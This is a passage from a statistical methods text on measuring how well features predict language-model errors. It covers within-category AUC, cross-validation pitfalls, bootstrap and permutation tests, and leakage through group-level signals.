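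When items are ranked by their true failure probabilities, neither the within-category part nor the between-category part can be negative. Suppose two independent items fail with probabilities p and q, where p is larger. The chance that only the riskier item fails is p(1 − q), which is larger than q(1 − p), the chance that only the other fails. Ranking the riskier item higher is therefore the better choice for every such pair, whether or not the items share a category. Estimated probabilities don't guarantee the right order, so either part can be negative on held-out data.

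### What happens as categories multiply

With K categories of equal size, the same-category share is

w = (1/K) × (1 − V / (r(1 − r)))

where r is the average base rate and V is the variance of the base rates across categories. So w is at most 1/K, and it gets smaller as the base rates spread out. With eleven equally large hazard categories it can't exceed 0.09. A pooled AUC on such a benchmark mostly measures how well a score ranks items from different categories.

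Brain decoding has a similar problem. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa et al., 2024) studies systems that reconstruct the image a person saw from a recording of their brain activity. A popular test checks whether the system's prediction is closer to the true image than to another image from the test set. Suppose the system recovers only the image's category. With k equally sized categories, the other image shares that category in 1/k of the comparisons, and the system gets half of those right. If it gets a fraction q of the rest right, its accuracy is 0.5/k + (1 − 1/k)q. With q = 1, this is 1 − 1/(2k), or 75% for two categories, 90% for five and 95% for ten.

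These values assume a large test set. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026) gives the exact probability that the other image shares the category, which is (n/k − 1)/(n − 1) for n images split equally among k categories. For 18 images in three categories of six, a decoder that knows only the category reaches 85.3%, while the simpler formula gives 83.3%.

The images in one widely used dataset fell into about 40 clusters, such as giraffes or tennis. With 40 equal categories, a decoder that identified only an image's category could reach a pairwise accuracy of almost 99%. When Shirakawa and colleagues removed a cluster from the training data, the decoder they tested often placed none of that cluster's images in the right cluster, but its pairwise accuracy was often still above chance.

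Each image belongs to one category, so a system that recovers the category can get every comparison between categories right. Error prediction differs because most prompt categories contain both failures and successes, so a category label will misorder some between-category pairs. In the two-category example, the label gets 90% of these pairs right, but it would get only 50% if all categories had the same base rate. The inflation is worst when failure rates are close to 100% in some categories and close to zero in others.

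### A small increment with good ranking inside categories

Those same conditions can make a very good feature look almost worthless. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks 1,000 times each and fails 2% of the time on five of them and 98% of the time on the others. If each task is a category, w is 0.008 and the category-only AUC is 0.980. Adding the strong feature from above, which fires on 90% of failures and 10% of successes, raises the AUC by 0.016 to 0.996. The same feature raised it by 0.205 in the two-category example, although the within-category AUC is 0.90 in both cases.

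The feature is still very useful to a developer who can run a task several times and keep one result. On a hard task, 2% of all runs succeed, compared with 15.5% of the runs on which the feature doesn't fire.

A small w also doesn't mean that the within-category AUC is imprecise, since precision depends on the number of items and pairs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the standard deviation that the pair-weighted within-category AUC would have if outcomes were shuffled at random inside each category:

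√(Σ f_k s_k (f_k + s_k + 1) / 12) / Σ f_k s_k

The formula applies to scores without ties. For the ten tasks it gives 0.021, so a continuous score with a within-category AUC of 0.60 would be clearly distinguishable from chance, even though fewer than 1% of all pairs come from the same task.

Using more categories doesn't always shrink the increment. If we split A and B into ten categories each and keep the base rates at 10% and 50%, w falls from 0.405 to 0.040. The within-category part of the fine-grained feature's increment falls from 0.081 to 0.008, but the total stays at 0.081 because the feature now also separates failures from successes in different categories with the same base rate. The category-only model leaves those pairs tied.

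A gain in AUC can therefore come almost entirely from pairs between categories. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues first predicted failure in one of their agent datasets from the other runs of the same model on the same task, then added features of the current run, which raised the AUC from 0.894 to 0.923. In this dataset w is below 0.0001, so pairs from the same model and task can contribute at most 0.0001 to the gain of 0.029. The dataset has only about three runs per model and task. Two other runs give a very rough estimate of difficulty, which the current run probably helped to refine. The gain is not evidence that the features help predict which of several runs by the same model on the same task will fail.

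### Averaging over categories

The within-category AUC in the formula is the average of the categories' AUCs, weighted by the number of pairs in each. Other weights are possible, and the choice matters when a feature works better in some categories than in others, for example if its AUC is 0.80 in category A and 0.60 in category B.

| Weights | Share of A | Share of B | Average AUC | What it estimates |
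|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26% | 74% | 0.653 | The chance of ordering a random same-category pair correctly |
| Failures | 17% | 83% | 0.633 | The chance that a random failure outranks a random success from its own category |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 0.700 | The expected AUC in a randomly chosen category |

Pair weights are higher for larger categories and for base rates closer to one half. Doubling a category's size at the same base rate quadruples its weight. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) use these weights in *LPDS* to test predictors of wrong answers. They took 100 problem templates from each of three datasets (school maths, finance and engineering), generated 1,000 versions of each template with different names and numbers, and computed an AUC for each template. Their best predictor is the distance between a response's average hidden state and those of correct responses to the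 same template.

For Llama-3.1-8B, this distance reached an average AUC of 0.74 to 0.80 on the three datasets. Prompt perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model, had an AUC between 0.49 and 0.54. Every comparison is between versions of the same problem, so differences in difficulty between templates can't contribute to the distance's AUC. However, the method needs several correct answers to the same template, which a tester won't have for an unfamiliar prompt.

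Equal weights make sense when every category matters in its own right, as hazard categories often do. But they give a category with one failure and ten successes as much influence as one with thousands of pairs, so the average can be very noisy. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use pair weights for their main results and equal weights as a check. Bulut chose failure weights in advance for a probe of early reasoning and got 0.496, compared with 0.515 under pair weights. Neither can be distinguished from chance, so the choice of weights didn't affect his conclusion.

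A category with only failures or only successes has no AUC. Weighting by the number of success-failure pairs drops it automatically, since it has none. With other weights, the analyst has to drop it explicitly. Entering it as 0.5 would pull the average towards chance, even though the feature's ranking can't be tested there. The average then covers only categories with both outcomes. If a model fails on every prompt in its hardest categories, most of its failures may be missing from the estimate.

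Whether a category drops out also depends on how many items it has. A task with success probability q shows both outcomes in r attempts with probability 1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r. For a task that fails 10% of the time, this is 18% with two attempts and 65% with ten. When a benchmark has few attempts per task, many tasks that can both succeed and fail therefore drop out, and those that remain tend to have failure rates closer to one half.

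### The covariate-adjusted ROC curve

Failure weights also link the within-category AUC to an established method in biostatistics, the covariate-adjusted ROC curve. Janes and Pepe (2009), in *Adjusting for covariate effects on classification accuracy*, proposed this curve for medical markers whose values depend on something other than the disease, such as the patient's characteristics or how a laboratory handles the specimen.

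An ordinary ROC curve plots the share of failures above each threshold against the share of successes above it. The adjusted curve uses a separate threshold for each category, set so that the same share of successes lies above it in every category. At 10%, for example, the curve shows the share of failures a detector would catch with a 10% false-alarm rate in every category. A detector would work this way if its developer followed Cherif's advice to set a separate threshold for each domain and aimed for equal false-alarm rates.

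The area under the adjusted curve is the failure-weighted average from the table. Each failure contributes the share of successes in its own category that it outranks, with ties counted as half. The average of these shares over all failures is Σ f_k A_k / F, where A_k is the AUC in category k.

The adjusted curve can also handle a continuous covariate such as prompt length. Few prompts have exactly the same length, so there are hardly any failures and successes that can be compared directly. The analyst instead models how the scores of successes depend on length, then checks how high each failure scores relative to successes of the same length. The accuracy of the result depends on how well that model fits.

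### Conditional logistic regression

The combined model estimates a coefficient for every category, which biases the estimate of β when there are many categories with few items each. If every category has two items, ordinary maximum likelihood gives an estimate of β that is twice the true value, however many categories there are. A true odds ratio of 3 would be estimated as about 9.

Conditional logistic regression avoids this by comparing only items of the same category. Take items i and j from category k, and suppose we know that exactly one of them failed. Their odds of failure are e^(α_k + βx_i) and e^(α_k + βx_j), where α_k is the category's own intercept. The probability that i is the one that failed is

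e^(α_k + βx_i) / (e^(α_k + βx_i) + e^(α_k + βx_j)) = e^(βx_i) / (e^(βx_i) + e^(βx_j))

The category term cancels, so the analyst doesn't need to estimate it. In larger categories, the method holds the number of failures fixed and compares the set of items that failed with every other set of the same size. The estimate of β is the value that makes the observed failures most probable.

A category whose items all have the same outcome has only one possible set, so it doesn't affect β. A feature that is constant within categories cancels along with α_k, so the method can't estimate its coefficient.

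For a yes-or-no feature, only pairs in which it fires on exactly one of the two items carry information about β. The odds ratio is the number of these pairs in which it fires on the failure, divided by the number in which it fires on the success. In the two-category example, this gives 48/8 = 6 for the fine-grained feature and 36/6 = 6 for the masked one. Their within-category AUCs still differ, at 0.70 and 0.65, because the masked feature leaves more pairs tied.

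Besides testing β, conditional logistic regression is mainly useful for training a score to rank items within categories. It doesn't produce failure probabilities and can't rank items across categories. A probe trained on pooled data may learn mostly to recognise hard tasks, so a within-category AUC near 0.5 doesn't prove that its inputs contain no information about failure within categories. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore also trained a conditional logistic model on comparisons between runs of the same model on the same task.

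### Choosing between the two measures

Biostatisticians treat ranking within categories and ranking between categories as separate questions. In *Accommodating covariates in ROC analysis*, Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009) recommend adjusting for a covariate when it shifts the marker among healthy people, and modelling the ROC curve when it changes how well the marker works. When the covariate helps predict the disease, they combine it with the marker and measure the gain in accuracy. Kerr and Pepe likewise distinguish adjusting for a covariate from modelling risk jointly with it, and describe the conditions under which the two are the same.

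The choice of measure for an error predictor depends mainly on which items will be ranked against each other. If they always share a category, as ten attempts at one task do, the within-category AUC is the relevant measure, ideally computed for that category alone. If a tester knows the category labels and can review 200 prompts from a whole benchmark, the ranking is across categories, so the AUC increment is more relevant.

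If each problem is its own category and has only one attempt, w is 0 and there is no within-category AUC. Bulut points out that the only option then is to measure how much the feature adds to a baseline that uses the question but nothing from the attempt. With many attempts per problem, the analyst can measure ranking within problems directly.

Reporting both measures is useful when they are available, because they can disagree. A high within-category AUC with a small increment usually means the labels already settle most comparisons between categories. A clear increment with a within-category AUC near 0.5 may mean the feature only improves a poor estimate of the base rates, as probably happened in the agent dataset above. It could also mean that the feature works in opposite directions in different categories and the model includes interactions. The AUC for each category would show whether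 the direction differs.

Like the increment, the within-category AUC depends on how the questions are grouped. When the tester splits chemistry into calculation and recall, the within-category AUC of the feature that fires on exactly the chemistry calculation questions falls from 0.72 to 0.5.

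## Cross-validating the AUC increment and measuring its uncertainty

In the two-category example, the analyst fits the models and computes their AUCs on the same 1,000 prompts. This favours the combined model even when the feature is worthless. Suppose the feature is a random number. Its fitted coefficient β will be close to 0 but never exactly 0, and even a tiny β breaks every tie inside a category. The sign of β follows chance patterns in the data, so the broken ties fall in the right order slightly more often than not. On average, the random number raises the AUC by about 0.007. A probe with hundreds of inputs can gain far more. Cross-validation removes this advantage by scoring each prompt with a model fitted without that prompt's outcome.

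### One set of folds for all three models

For cross-validation, the analyst splits the data into parts called folds, usually five or ten, and holds out each fold in turn. The comparison takes six steps:

1. Assign every prompt to a fold once and save the assignment.
2. Hold out one fold and treat the others as training data.
3. Fit everything that depends on data using the training data alone. This includes scaling, feature selection and tuning as well as the regression coefficients.
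4. Predict failure for the held-out prompts with the category-only, feature-only and combined models. These are the out-of-fold predictions.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other fold.
6. Compute the three AUCs from the out-of-fold predictions and subtract the category-only AUC from the combined AUC.

Using the same folds for all three models makes the AUC difference paired. If a fold contains unusually hard prompts, all three models rank them badly, and much of the shared drop in AUC cancels when the analyst subtracts one AUC from another.

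Most mistakes happen in step 3. Kazei rescales 2,048 hidden-state values, compresses them to 16 components and fits a logistic regression. He fits the rescaling and the compression on the training folds only, and runs his prompt-based baselines on the same folds. Rescaling on all the data would probably do little harm, since it doesn't use the outcomes. Choosing features by their correlation with failure does use them, so doing that on all the data can inflate the AUC. If an analyst took 2,048 columns of random numbers for 784 questions, kept the 20 that correlated best with failure on all the questions and then cross-validated, the AUC would come out above 0.7.

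### Which prompts belong in the same fold

Each fold should have roughly the same mix of categories and outcomes as the whole dataset. With ten folds, each fold in the two-category example gets 5 failures and 45 successes from A, and 25 failures and 25 successes from B. Without this balance, a rare category's few failures could all land in one fold, and when that fold is held out, the category-only model would be trained on no failures from that category.

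Prompts that are versions of one another must stay in the same fold. This applies to paraphrases, prompts built from one template, one harmful request wrapped in several jailbreaks, and repeated runs of a single prompt. Suppose a fraud request has ten paraphrases and the language model fails on nine of them. If seven are in the training data and three are held out, a probe can identify the request and give the held-out versions a high score. The label "fraud" doesn't distinguish this request from other fraud requests, so the AUC increment goes up. The probe would not have this advantage on requests that weren't in the training data.

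The two rules can conflict because large groups are hard to spread evenly. Grouping should take priority, since no later step can undo the leak from a split group, while several methods can correct for imperfect balance.

### Holding out whole categories

To test whether a feature works on an untested category, such as a new harm type, the analyst holds out all of one category, B, trains on the rest and checks how well the feature ranks the prompts in B. The category-only model has no coefficient for B, so it gives every prompt there the same prediction and its AUC in B is 0.5. The analyst then reports the feature's AUC within B. An AUC increment makes little sense here, because it measures what the feature adds to a known base rate and the base rate of B is unknown.

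A feature can pass one of these tests and fail the other. For example, a hidden-state pattern that accompanies errors in medical answers may not exist in legal ones. A probe could then show a clear increment when both subjects are in the training data, but none on a subject left out of training.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues combine the two designs. They train failure predictors on some coding tasks, use them to score runs of other tasks, and compare failed and successful runs of the same task. The task is both the held-out group and the category for the within-category AUC. Each task lies entirely in one fold, so a single trained model scores all its runs, which avoids a problem that arises when a category is spread over several folds.

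### How pooling folds reverses the ranking within categories

In step 6, pooling the out-of-fold predictions from all folds to compute a single AUC can push the category-only model's AUC below 0.5 within categories.

The extreme case is leave-one-out cross-validation, in which every prompt is its own fold. The category-only model then scores each prompt by the failure rate of the other prompts in its category, which causes the reversal described earlier. In a category of 10 prompts with 4 failures, each failure gets 3/9 and each success gets 4/9, so the AUC is 0. Adding a large random number to each prediction would raise the AUC to about 0.5, so the random number would appear to add about 0.5.

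Larger folds produce a milder version of the same problem. An analyst might split the two-category example into ten folds, each with 50 prompts from each category, without balancing the outcomes. One fold might then contain 30 failures from B and another only 20. B's failure rate in the training data would be 220/450, or 0.489, for the first fold and 230/450, or 0.511, for the second, so the fold with more failures gets the lower prediction. On average, the category-only model's within-category AUC falls to about 0.38 in A and 0.43 in B, and its pooled AUC falls from 0.738 to about 0.70. A strong continuous feature outweighs such small shifts, so the combined model's AUC hardly changes and the increment is about 0.03 too large.

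*Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* (Parker, Günter and Bedo, 2007) analysed the same effect for classifiers of gene-activity data. The class shares in a training set and its test fold are perfectly negatively correlated, because any item missing from one is in the other. In the paper's simulations with ten folds, the pooled AUC on random data could drop below 0.3. Parker, Günter and Bedo found that the effect fades as the real signal gets stronger. The worst case is therefore a category-only model, which has no signal within a category.

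Balancing the folds by category and outcome removes the effect when the numbers divide evenly, as in the two-category example, but rare failures don't. If a category has 3 failures among 200 prompts and is split into ten folds of 20, three folds contain one failure each. The model predicts a failure probability of 2/180 for prompts in those three folds and 3/180 for prompts in the other seven. Each failure therefore ties with the 57 successes in those three folds and ranks below the other 140, which gives an AUC of 0.14.

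Parker and colleagues recommend computing an AUC in each fold and averaging the results. Within a fold, every prompt in a category gets the same category-only prediction, so the within-category AUC is 0.5, as it should be. Each fold must contain a reasonable number of failures and successes, which rules out leave-one-out. When the folds are too small, they propose randomly deleting a few training items so that every training set has the same class counts. Applied to each category, this would leave 2 failures and 177 successes in every training set of the 200-prompt example, and the predictions would again be equal. It would also discard a third of the available failures in seven of the ten training sets.

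Another option is to score every item in a category by the category's overall failure rate, including the item's own outcome. This restores the ties, but it raises the category-only model's AUC when categories are small. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared the two ways of scoring on tau2-bench, a benchmark of tool use with about four runs for each combination of model and task. Across 18 subsets, the median pooled AUC was 0.954 with the overall rate and 0.855 with the rate of the other runs. The first figure is too high because each run's outcome is counted in its own score, and the second is probably somewhat low because three runs estimate a failure rate poorly. Their main analysis therefore uses the rate of the other runs for the pooled AUC and the overall rate within tasks. They don't give a within-task AUC for the combined model, since the rate of the other runs would reveal each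 run's outcome.

The cleanest solution is to estimate the base rate from other data. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, study seven language models that each attempt 500 software issues. They measure an issue's difficulty by the share of 16 other models that fail on it. This score uses none of the outcomes under test, so neither problem can occur. But it assumes that an issue's difficulty for the outside models resembles its difficulty for the models under test.

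### Choosing the best of many layers or features

Choosing the best of several candidates on the held-out data biases the increment upwards. Suppose a researcher probes 29 layers that all add nothing, and the chance errors in their measured gains are independent with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best layer will on average show a gain of about 0.020, which would look like a real result when compared with one fixed baseline.

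Kazei's comparison has a smaller version of the problem. He compares the best of 29 layers with the best of four prompt-based baselines. If the errors were independent, the best of four would be about 1.0 standard deviation above its true value and the best of 29 about 2.0, so half of the layers' advantage from selection would remain. Neighbouring layers give similar results, which reduces that advantage further. He notes that the expected margin is still slightly positive when the hidden state has no signal, and that margins within a couple of percentage points of zero carry this bias.

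Nested cross-validation solves this by choosing the layer using only the training data. The analyst splits each training set into inner folds, picks the layer that does best on them, refits the probe on the whole training set, and then scores the held-out fold. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues choose the strength of their probe's penalty this way. The chosen layer may differ between folds, so the result describes the whole procedure, including the search, rather than any one layer.

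The category-only baseline should be tuned as carefully as the combined model. If the combined model has a tuned penalty and the baseline runs on default settings, part of the increment may come from the tuning. An analyst who tries five sets of categories and reports the one with the largest increment may also overstate what the feature adds.

### Confidence intervals for the increment

A paired bootstrap estimates how much the increment would vary with a different sample of prompts. The analyst resamples the prompts with replacement to the original sample size, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. The analyst then computes both AUCs on the same resampled prompts and takes the difference. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of these differences form the confidence interval.

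The bootstrap should resample the same groups that were kept together in the cross-validation folds. Repeated runs of one task tend to end the same way, so resampling single runs would produce intervals that are too narrow. In one of the agent datasets of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, about 70% of the variance in outcomes lies between combinations of model and task, with roughly three runs for each combination. For estimating an average failure rate, three such runs provide about as much information as 1.25 independent runs. They therefore resample whole combinations, and when they compare predictors, they use the same resamples for both.

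The analyst should resample the categories too if they are themselves a sample, such as 100 templates out of many possible ones. A fixed list of eleven hazards would be the same if the study were repeated, so in that case the analyst should resample only the prompts within each hazard.

The quick version of the bootstrap keeps the out-of-fold predictions fixed and resamples only the prompts used to evaluate them. This leaves out the variation from training the models on different data. A fuller version repeats the whole cross-validation on each resampled dataset. All copies of a prompt must then go into the same fold, or models will score prompts they were trained on.

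Repeated subsampling can resemble a bootstrap but measure something different. Kazei draws 30 balanced subsamples from a question set and reports the lowest and highest margins. He calls this a range, explicitly not a confidence interval, because it describes how much the margin varies between subsamples of the same questions, not the uncertainty from the choice of those questions.

### Shuffling outcomes within categories

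A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a result at least as good as the observed one. To test a feature's within-category AUC, the analyst shuffles the outcomes among the prompts in each category, recomputes the AUC, and repeats this thousands of times. Shuffling within categories leaves each category's failure rate unchanged. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an AUC at least as high as the observed one.

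Shuffling across the whole benchmark would test the wrong hypothesis, because it also destroys the link between category and failure. The proxy from the two-category example has a pooled AUC of 0.643, more than eight standard deviations above what such shuffles produce. The proxy is exactly at the chance value of 0.5 under shuffling within categories.

If harm type is the category and each prompt has ten runs, the analyst should swap whole sets of ten outcomes between prompts, because runs of the same prompt aren't independent.

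Parker and colleagues suggest also using shuffled outcomes to check the analysis itself. The analyst reruns the whole analysis on the shuffled outcomes, including feature selection and tuning. Since no feature can add information about shuffled outcomes, the average increment should be zero or slightly below. A clearly positive average points to a fault such as leakage from feature selection or the reversed ranking from pooled folds.

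### How small an effect the data can detect

For a score without ties, the standard deviation of the within-category AUC under shuffling follows from the formula of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues given earlier. In the two-category example:

- Category A contributes 22,500 × 501 / 12 = 939,375.
- Category B contributes 62,500 × 501 / 12 = 2,609,375.
- The square root of their sum is 1,884, and dividing by the 85,000 same-category pairs gives 0.022.

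A two-sided test at the 5% level is significant when the estimated within-category AUC is at least 1.96 standard deviations from 0.5. For 80% of studies to reach that threshold, the true value must be another 0.84 standard deviations away, or 2.80 in total. The smallest within-category AUC that this benchmark can reliably detect is therefore 0.5 + 2.80 × 0.022, or about 0.562. Since same-category pairs make up 40.5% of all pairs, this corresponds to an AUC increment of about 0.025 from ranking within categories.

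Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many prompts. Splitting the same prompts into more categories barely changes it. With ten subcategories of A and ten of B at the same base rates, the standard deviation is still 0.022, even though only a tenth as many pairs remain. Ties reduce the standard deviation, to about 0.017 for the yes-or-no masked feature. These figures assume independent prompts, so a benchmark made of paraphrases has less power than an equally large benchmark of independent prompts.

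### Why the DeLong test struggles with nested models

*Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* describes the DeLong test as dividing the difference between the two models' AUCs by its estimated standard error and comparing the result with a normal distribution. Chen and colleagues stress that the method treats both models as fixed and assumes the test data are independent of the training data.

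Nested models fitted and tested on the same data break these assumptions. If the new feature adds nothing, its coefficient is close to 0 and the two models rank the items almost identically. The difference in AUC and its uncertainty then both shrink towards 0. Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2012) showed in *Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models* that the difference has a degenerate distribution in this case, so the normal distribution is the wrong reference.

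Pepe, Kerr and colleagues measured the consequences in simulations. The baseline marker was continuous, with an AUC of 0.70, and the new marker was either noise or weakly predictive. The table gives their results for 100 cases and 900 controls, with every test at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%.

| Test | False positives when the marker is noise | Weak marker detected |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of the new marker | 5.1% | 90.8% |
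| AUC gain, DeLong | 0.2% | 28.0% |
| AUC gain, bootstrap without refitting | 0.2% | 29.1% |
| AUC gain, bootstrap with refitting | 1.4% | 66.6% |
| AUC gain, ideal threshold | 5.0% | 79.9% |

The last row uses a threshold that the researchers could find only because they knew the true distribution. Even with that threshold, the AUC test missed more real effects than the coefficient test. Refitting the models in every bootstrap sample helps a lot but doesn't eliminate the difference.

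A baseline made only of category labels, however, leaves all same-category pairs tied. Any nonzero coefficient on the feature breaks those ties, so the two rankings don't converge when the feature is worthless. Pepe, Kerr and colleagues point out that without any baseline variables, the AUC comparison becomes an ordinary rank test of the new feature, which is valid. The severe loss of power therefore applies mainly when the baseline also contains continuous variables such as prompt length. But the gain measured on the fitted data is still biased upwards, as with the random number at the start of this section.

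Cross-validation doesn't make the DeLong test safe either, because the predictions come from several models, each trained on items that the others are tested on. A single split into training and test data meets the independence requirement, but uses only part of the data for each.

For a single score, the likelihood-ratio test of its coefficient remains the best test, provided the prompts are independent. A probe with thousands of inputs has no single coefficient to test, so Shi and Assunção reduce each predictor to one out-of-fold score per run. They then use conditional logistic regression to check whether the score helps identify which runs of an issue failed, after controlling for the identity of the language model.

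### Showing that a gain is negligible

A non-significant result doesn't show that there is no gain, because a small study can miss a large one. Bulut's main test of early reasoning signals found no detectable gain, but the interval reached +0.167, and he describes the result as an absence of detected gain, not a demonstration of equivalence.

To show that a gain is negligible, the analyst must first choose an equivalence margin, the largest gain that would not matter in practice. The claim holds if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The level is 90% because the procedure uses two one-sided tests at 5%, one against each end of the margin. The following examples show the conclusions for some made-up intervals with a margin of ±0.02.

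| 90% interval for the AUC increment | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0.030 to 0.070 | The gain is larger than the margin. |
| 0.004 to 0.016 | There is a gain, but it is negligible. |
| −0.010 to 0.012 | No gain detected, and any gain is negligible. |
| −0.030 to 0.060 | No gain detected, but a useful one is possible. |

The first row corresponds to a stricter test of whether the improvement exceeds a stated minimum rather than zero. Pepe, Kerr and colleagues recommend this test to anyone who wants to test performance at all.

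Shi and Assunção set their margin at ±0.02 in advance. They correct for 50 comparisons with Holm's method, which applies the strictest threshold to the smallest p-value and gradually looser ones to the others. Their pooled test barely measures ranking within issues directly, because only 0.34% of their pairs of a failed and a successful run come from the same issue. Even perfect ranking within issues could add less than 0.002 to the pooled AUC through those pairs. A signal about the current run should also help to rank runs of different issues with similar difficulty, so the pooled test is still informative. But a claim about ranking within issues needs its own margin on the within-issue AUC.

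The margin should depend on the decision at hand. The weak feature discussed earlier had an increment of 0.010, which would count as negligible under a margin of ±0.02. But it would help a tester find about 62 more failures, which matters if the feature takes almost no compute.

Showing equivalence within ±0.02 can also take more than 1,000 prompts. In the two-category example with 1,000 prompts, the increment for a worthless score without ties has a standard deviation of about 0.009. A 90% interval then extends about 0.015 to either side of the estimate and fits inside ±0.02 only if the estimate is within about 0.005 of zero, which happens in roughly 44% of studies. Raising that share to 80% would take about 1,700 prompts.

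Confidence intervals for an AUC gain near zero are approximate. *Limited Incremental Value of Six Haemogram-Derived Inflammatory Indices for Detecting Endometrial Carcinoma* finds no significant effect for its blood-count measures and reports DeLong intervals to bound the possible gain. It notes that Demler and colleagues did not check how often such intervals contain the true value when the true gain is zero.

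### Log loss and Brier score

AUC uses only the order of the predictions, so it can't show whether a predicted failure rate of 50% is correct. Two other measures can. If p is the predicted probability of failure and y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, then:

- Log loss is the average of −ln p over failures and −ln(1 − p) over successes, taken together.
- The Brier score is the average of (p − y)².

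In the two-category example, adding the fine-grained feature lowers the log loss from 0.509 to 0.449 and the Brier score from 0.170 to 0.146. Lower is better for both. *Assessing the performance of prediction models* (Steyerberg, Vickers and colleagues, 2010) lists the Brier score as a traditional measure of overall performance.

These measures can change while the AUC stays the same. The category-only model predicts 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B, which matches the true rates. A badly calibrated model that predicts 0.2 and 0.9 would have the same AUC, 0.738, because it ranks the prompts identically, but its log loss would be 0.783 and its Brier score 0.255. With the badly calibrated model, a developer who sends every prompt with a predicted risk above 80% to human review would send all of B, although only half of those prompts lead to errors.

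Features can also improve the ranking without making the probabilities much more accurate. In the agent dataset where features of the current run raised the AUC by 0.029, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the log loss fell by only about 0.010, from 0.350 to 0.340, and the Brier score stayed at 0.103.

Log loss and the Brier score are also useful checks on the pooled AUC. Both score each item separately, so they never compare items from different folds. In a large category, a shift in the predicted rate from 0.50 to 0.49 barely affects them, although it can reverse the order of thousands of pairs. If the AUC increment is clearly positive but neither measure improves, the analyst should look for a reversed ranking within categories before attributing the increment to the feature.

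Log loss is very sensitive to confident mistakes. A failure with a predicted probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the sum that log loss averages, and a failure with a predicted probability of 0 makes the log loss infinite. A model can easily predict 0 for a category with no failures in the training data, unless the analyst uses one of the remedies described earlier. With the Brier score, a single mistake adds at most 1 to the corresponding sum.

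## The circularity objection to group-level signals

Some error predictors have a single value for a whole category. A tester might score every fraud prompt by the average semantic entropy of all fraud prompts, or by the share of them on which earlier models failed. Such group-level signals often have a high pooled AUC. A natural objection is that this is circular, because the signal predicts errors only by reflecting which categories are hard, and a table of base rates would predict them just as well.

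The circularity objection combines four problems that can occur separately and need different tests. The signal may be constant within each category, it may contain the outcomes it is meant to predict, the categories may encode difficulty, or the feature may be the reason a category is hard.

### One value per category

Suppose several language models answer every prompt, and their average disagreement is 0.2 in category A and 0.6 in category B. If d is 1 for prompts in B and 0 for prompts in A, the signal equals 0.2 + 0.4d. Adding it to the category-only model gives:

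logit p = α + γd + β(0.2 + 0.4d) = (α + 0.2β) + (γ + 0.4β)d

The result is again a constant plus a coefficient times d, which is the category-only model. Both models make the same predictions, so the AUC increment is zero. The same happens with any number of categories and any values of the signal. A perfect group-level signal and a useless one both get an increment of zero, so a zero increment is not evidence for or against a group-level signal. A nonzero increment usually comes from a penalty on the category coefficients or from a bug.

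Dropping the category indicators doesn't help. In the two-category example, the number of letters in the category's name would fit the outcomes as well as the label does, as long as the two names differ in length. A likelihood-ratio test comparing a model that uses name length with one that has no predictors would give a highly significant statistic of 203.5. The test treats the 1,000 prompts as 1,000 independent pieces of evidence, but name length has only two values.

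The effective sample size is therefore the number of categories. With four categories, a random signal has a 1 in 24 chance of ranking them all correctly. Across the eleven MLCommons hazards, a correlation between a signal and the failure rate would have to reach about 0.60 to be significant at the 5% level. The true correlation would have to be about 0.76 for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. More prompts per hazard would make the failure rates more precise but would not increase the sample size beyond eleven.

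*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) includes a group-level analysis that compares the geometry of a model's hidden states for broad categories with the model's average accuracy on the matching group of tasks, such as naming national capitals in Japanese. Each group counts as one data point, however many questions it contains.

The random-intercept model described earlier can test a group-level signal while keeping the individual prompts in the data. The signal's value in category k, g_k, replaces the feature: logit p = μ + u_k + λg_k. Unlike indicator variables, the random intercepts allow λ to be estimated, and its standard error reflects how few categories there are.

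Many group-level signals are category averages of a score that varies between prompts. The tester can then split the score into the category average and each prompt's deviation from it. The circularity objection applies only to the average, and the deviations can still have a positive AUC increment.

### Signals that contain the outcomes

The circularity is real when a tester computes the signal from the same outcomes it will predict. Suppose a benchmark has many categories of two prompts each, and a coin flip decides whether the model fails on each prompt. No predictor can do better than an AUC of 0.5 without access to the outcomes. But suppose the tester scores each prompt by the observed failure rate of its category. In a quarter of the categories, both prompts fail, so both score 1. In another quarter, both succeed and score 0. In the remaining half, one fails and one succeeds, so both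 score 0.5.

Half of all failures therefore score 1 and half score 0.5, while half of all successes score 0.5 and half score 0. The failure scores higher in three quarters of failure-success pairs and ties in the remaining quarter. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875, even though the data are pure noise.

The inflation arises because each prompt's own outcome makes up half of its score. In larger categories that share is smaller.

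| Prompts per category | AUC of the observed failure rate on coin-flip outcomes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 0.746 |
| 10 | 0.676 |
| 50 | 0.580 |

Machine-learning practitioners know this problem from target encoding, which replaces a category label with the average outcome in that category. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, added a meaningless category label to eight datasets and computed the average outcomes before splitting off the test data. A logistic regression that used these averages alongside the real features gained 0.059 in held-out AUC with about two items per category, 0.029 with five and 0.006 with fifty.

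These gains are smaller than in the coin-flip example, partly because the real features already rank most items correctly. With five items per category, the gain averaged over three kinds of classifier was 0.098 on a dataset where the AUC without the leak was 0.703, and practically zero on a dataset where the AUC without the leak was 0.997. Error predictors for language models are usually closer to the first case.

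Leakage can also hurt a model when it involves only training outcomes. *Regularized target encoding outperforms traditional methods in supervised machine learning* (2021) points out that the average outcome in a tiny category is close to each training item's own outcome, so the model learns to rely heavily on that average and then does badly on test data.

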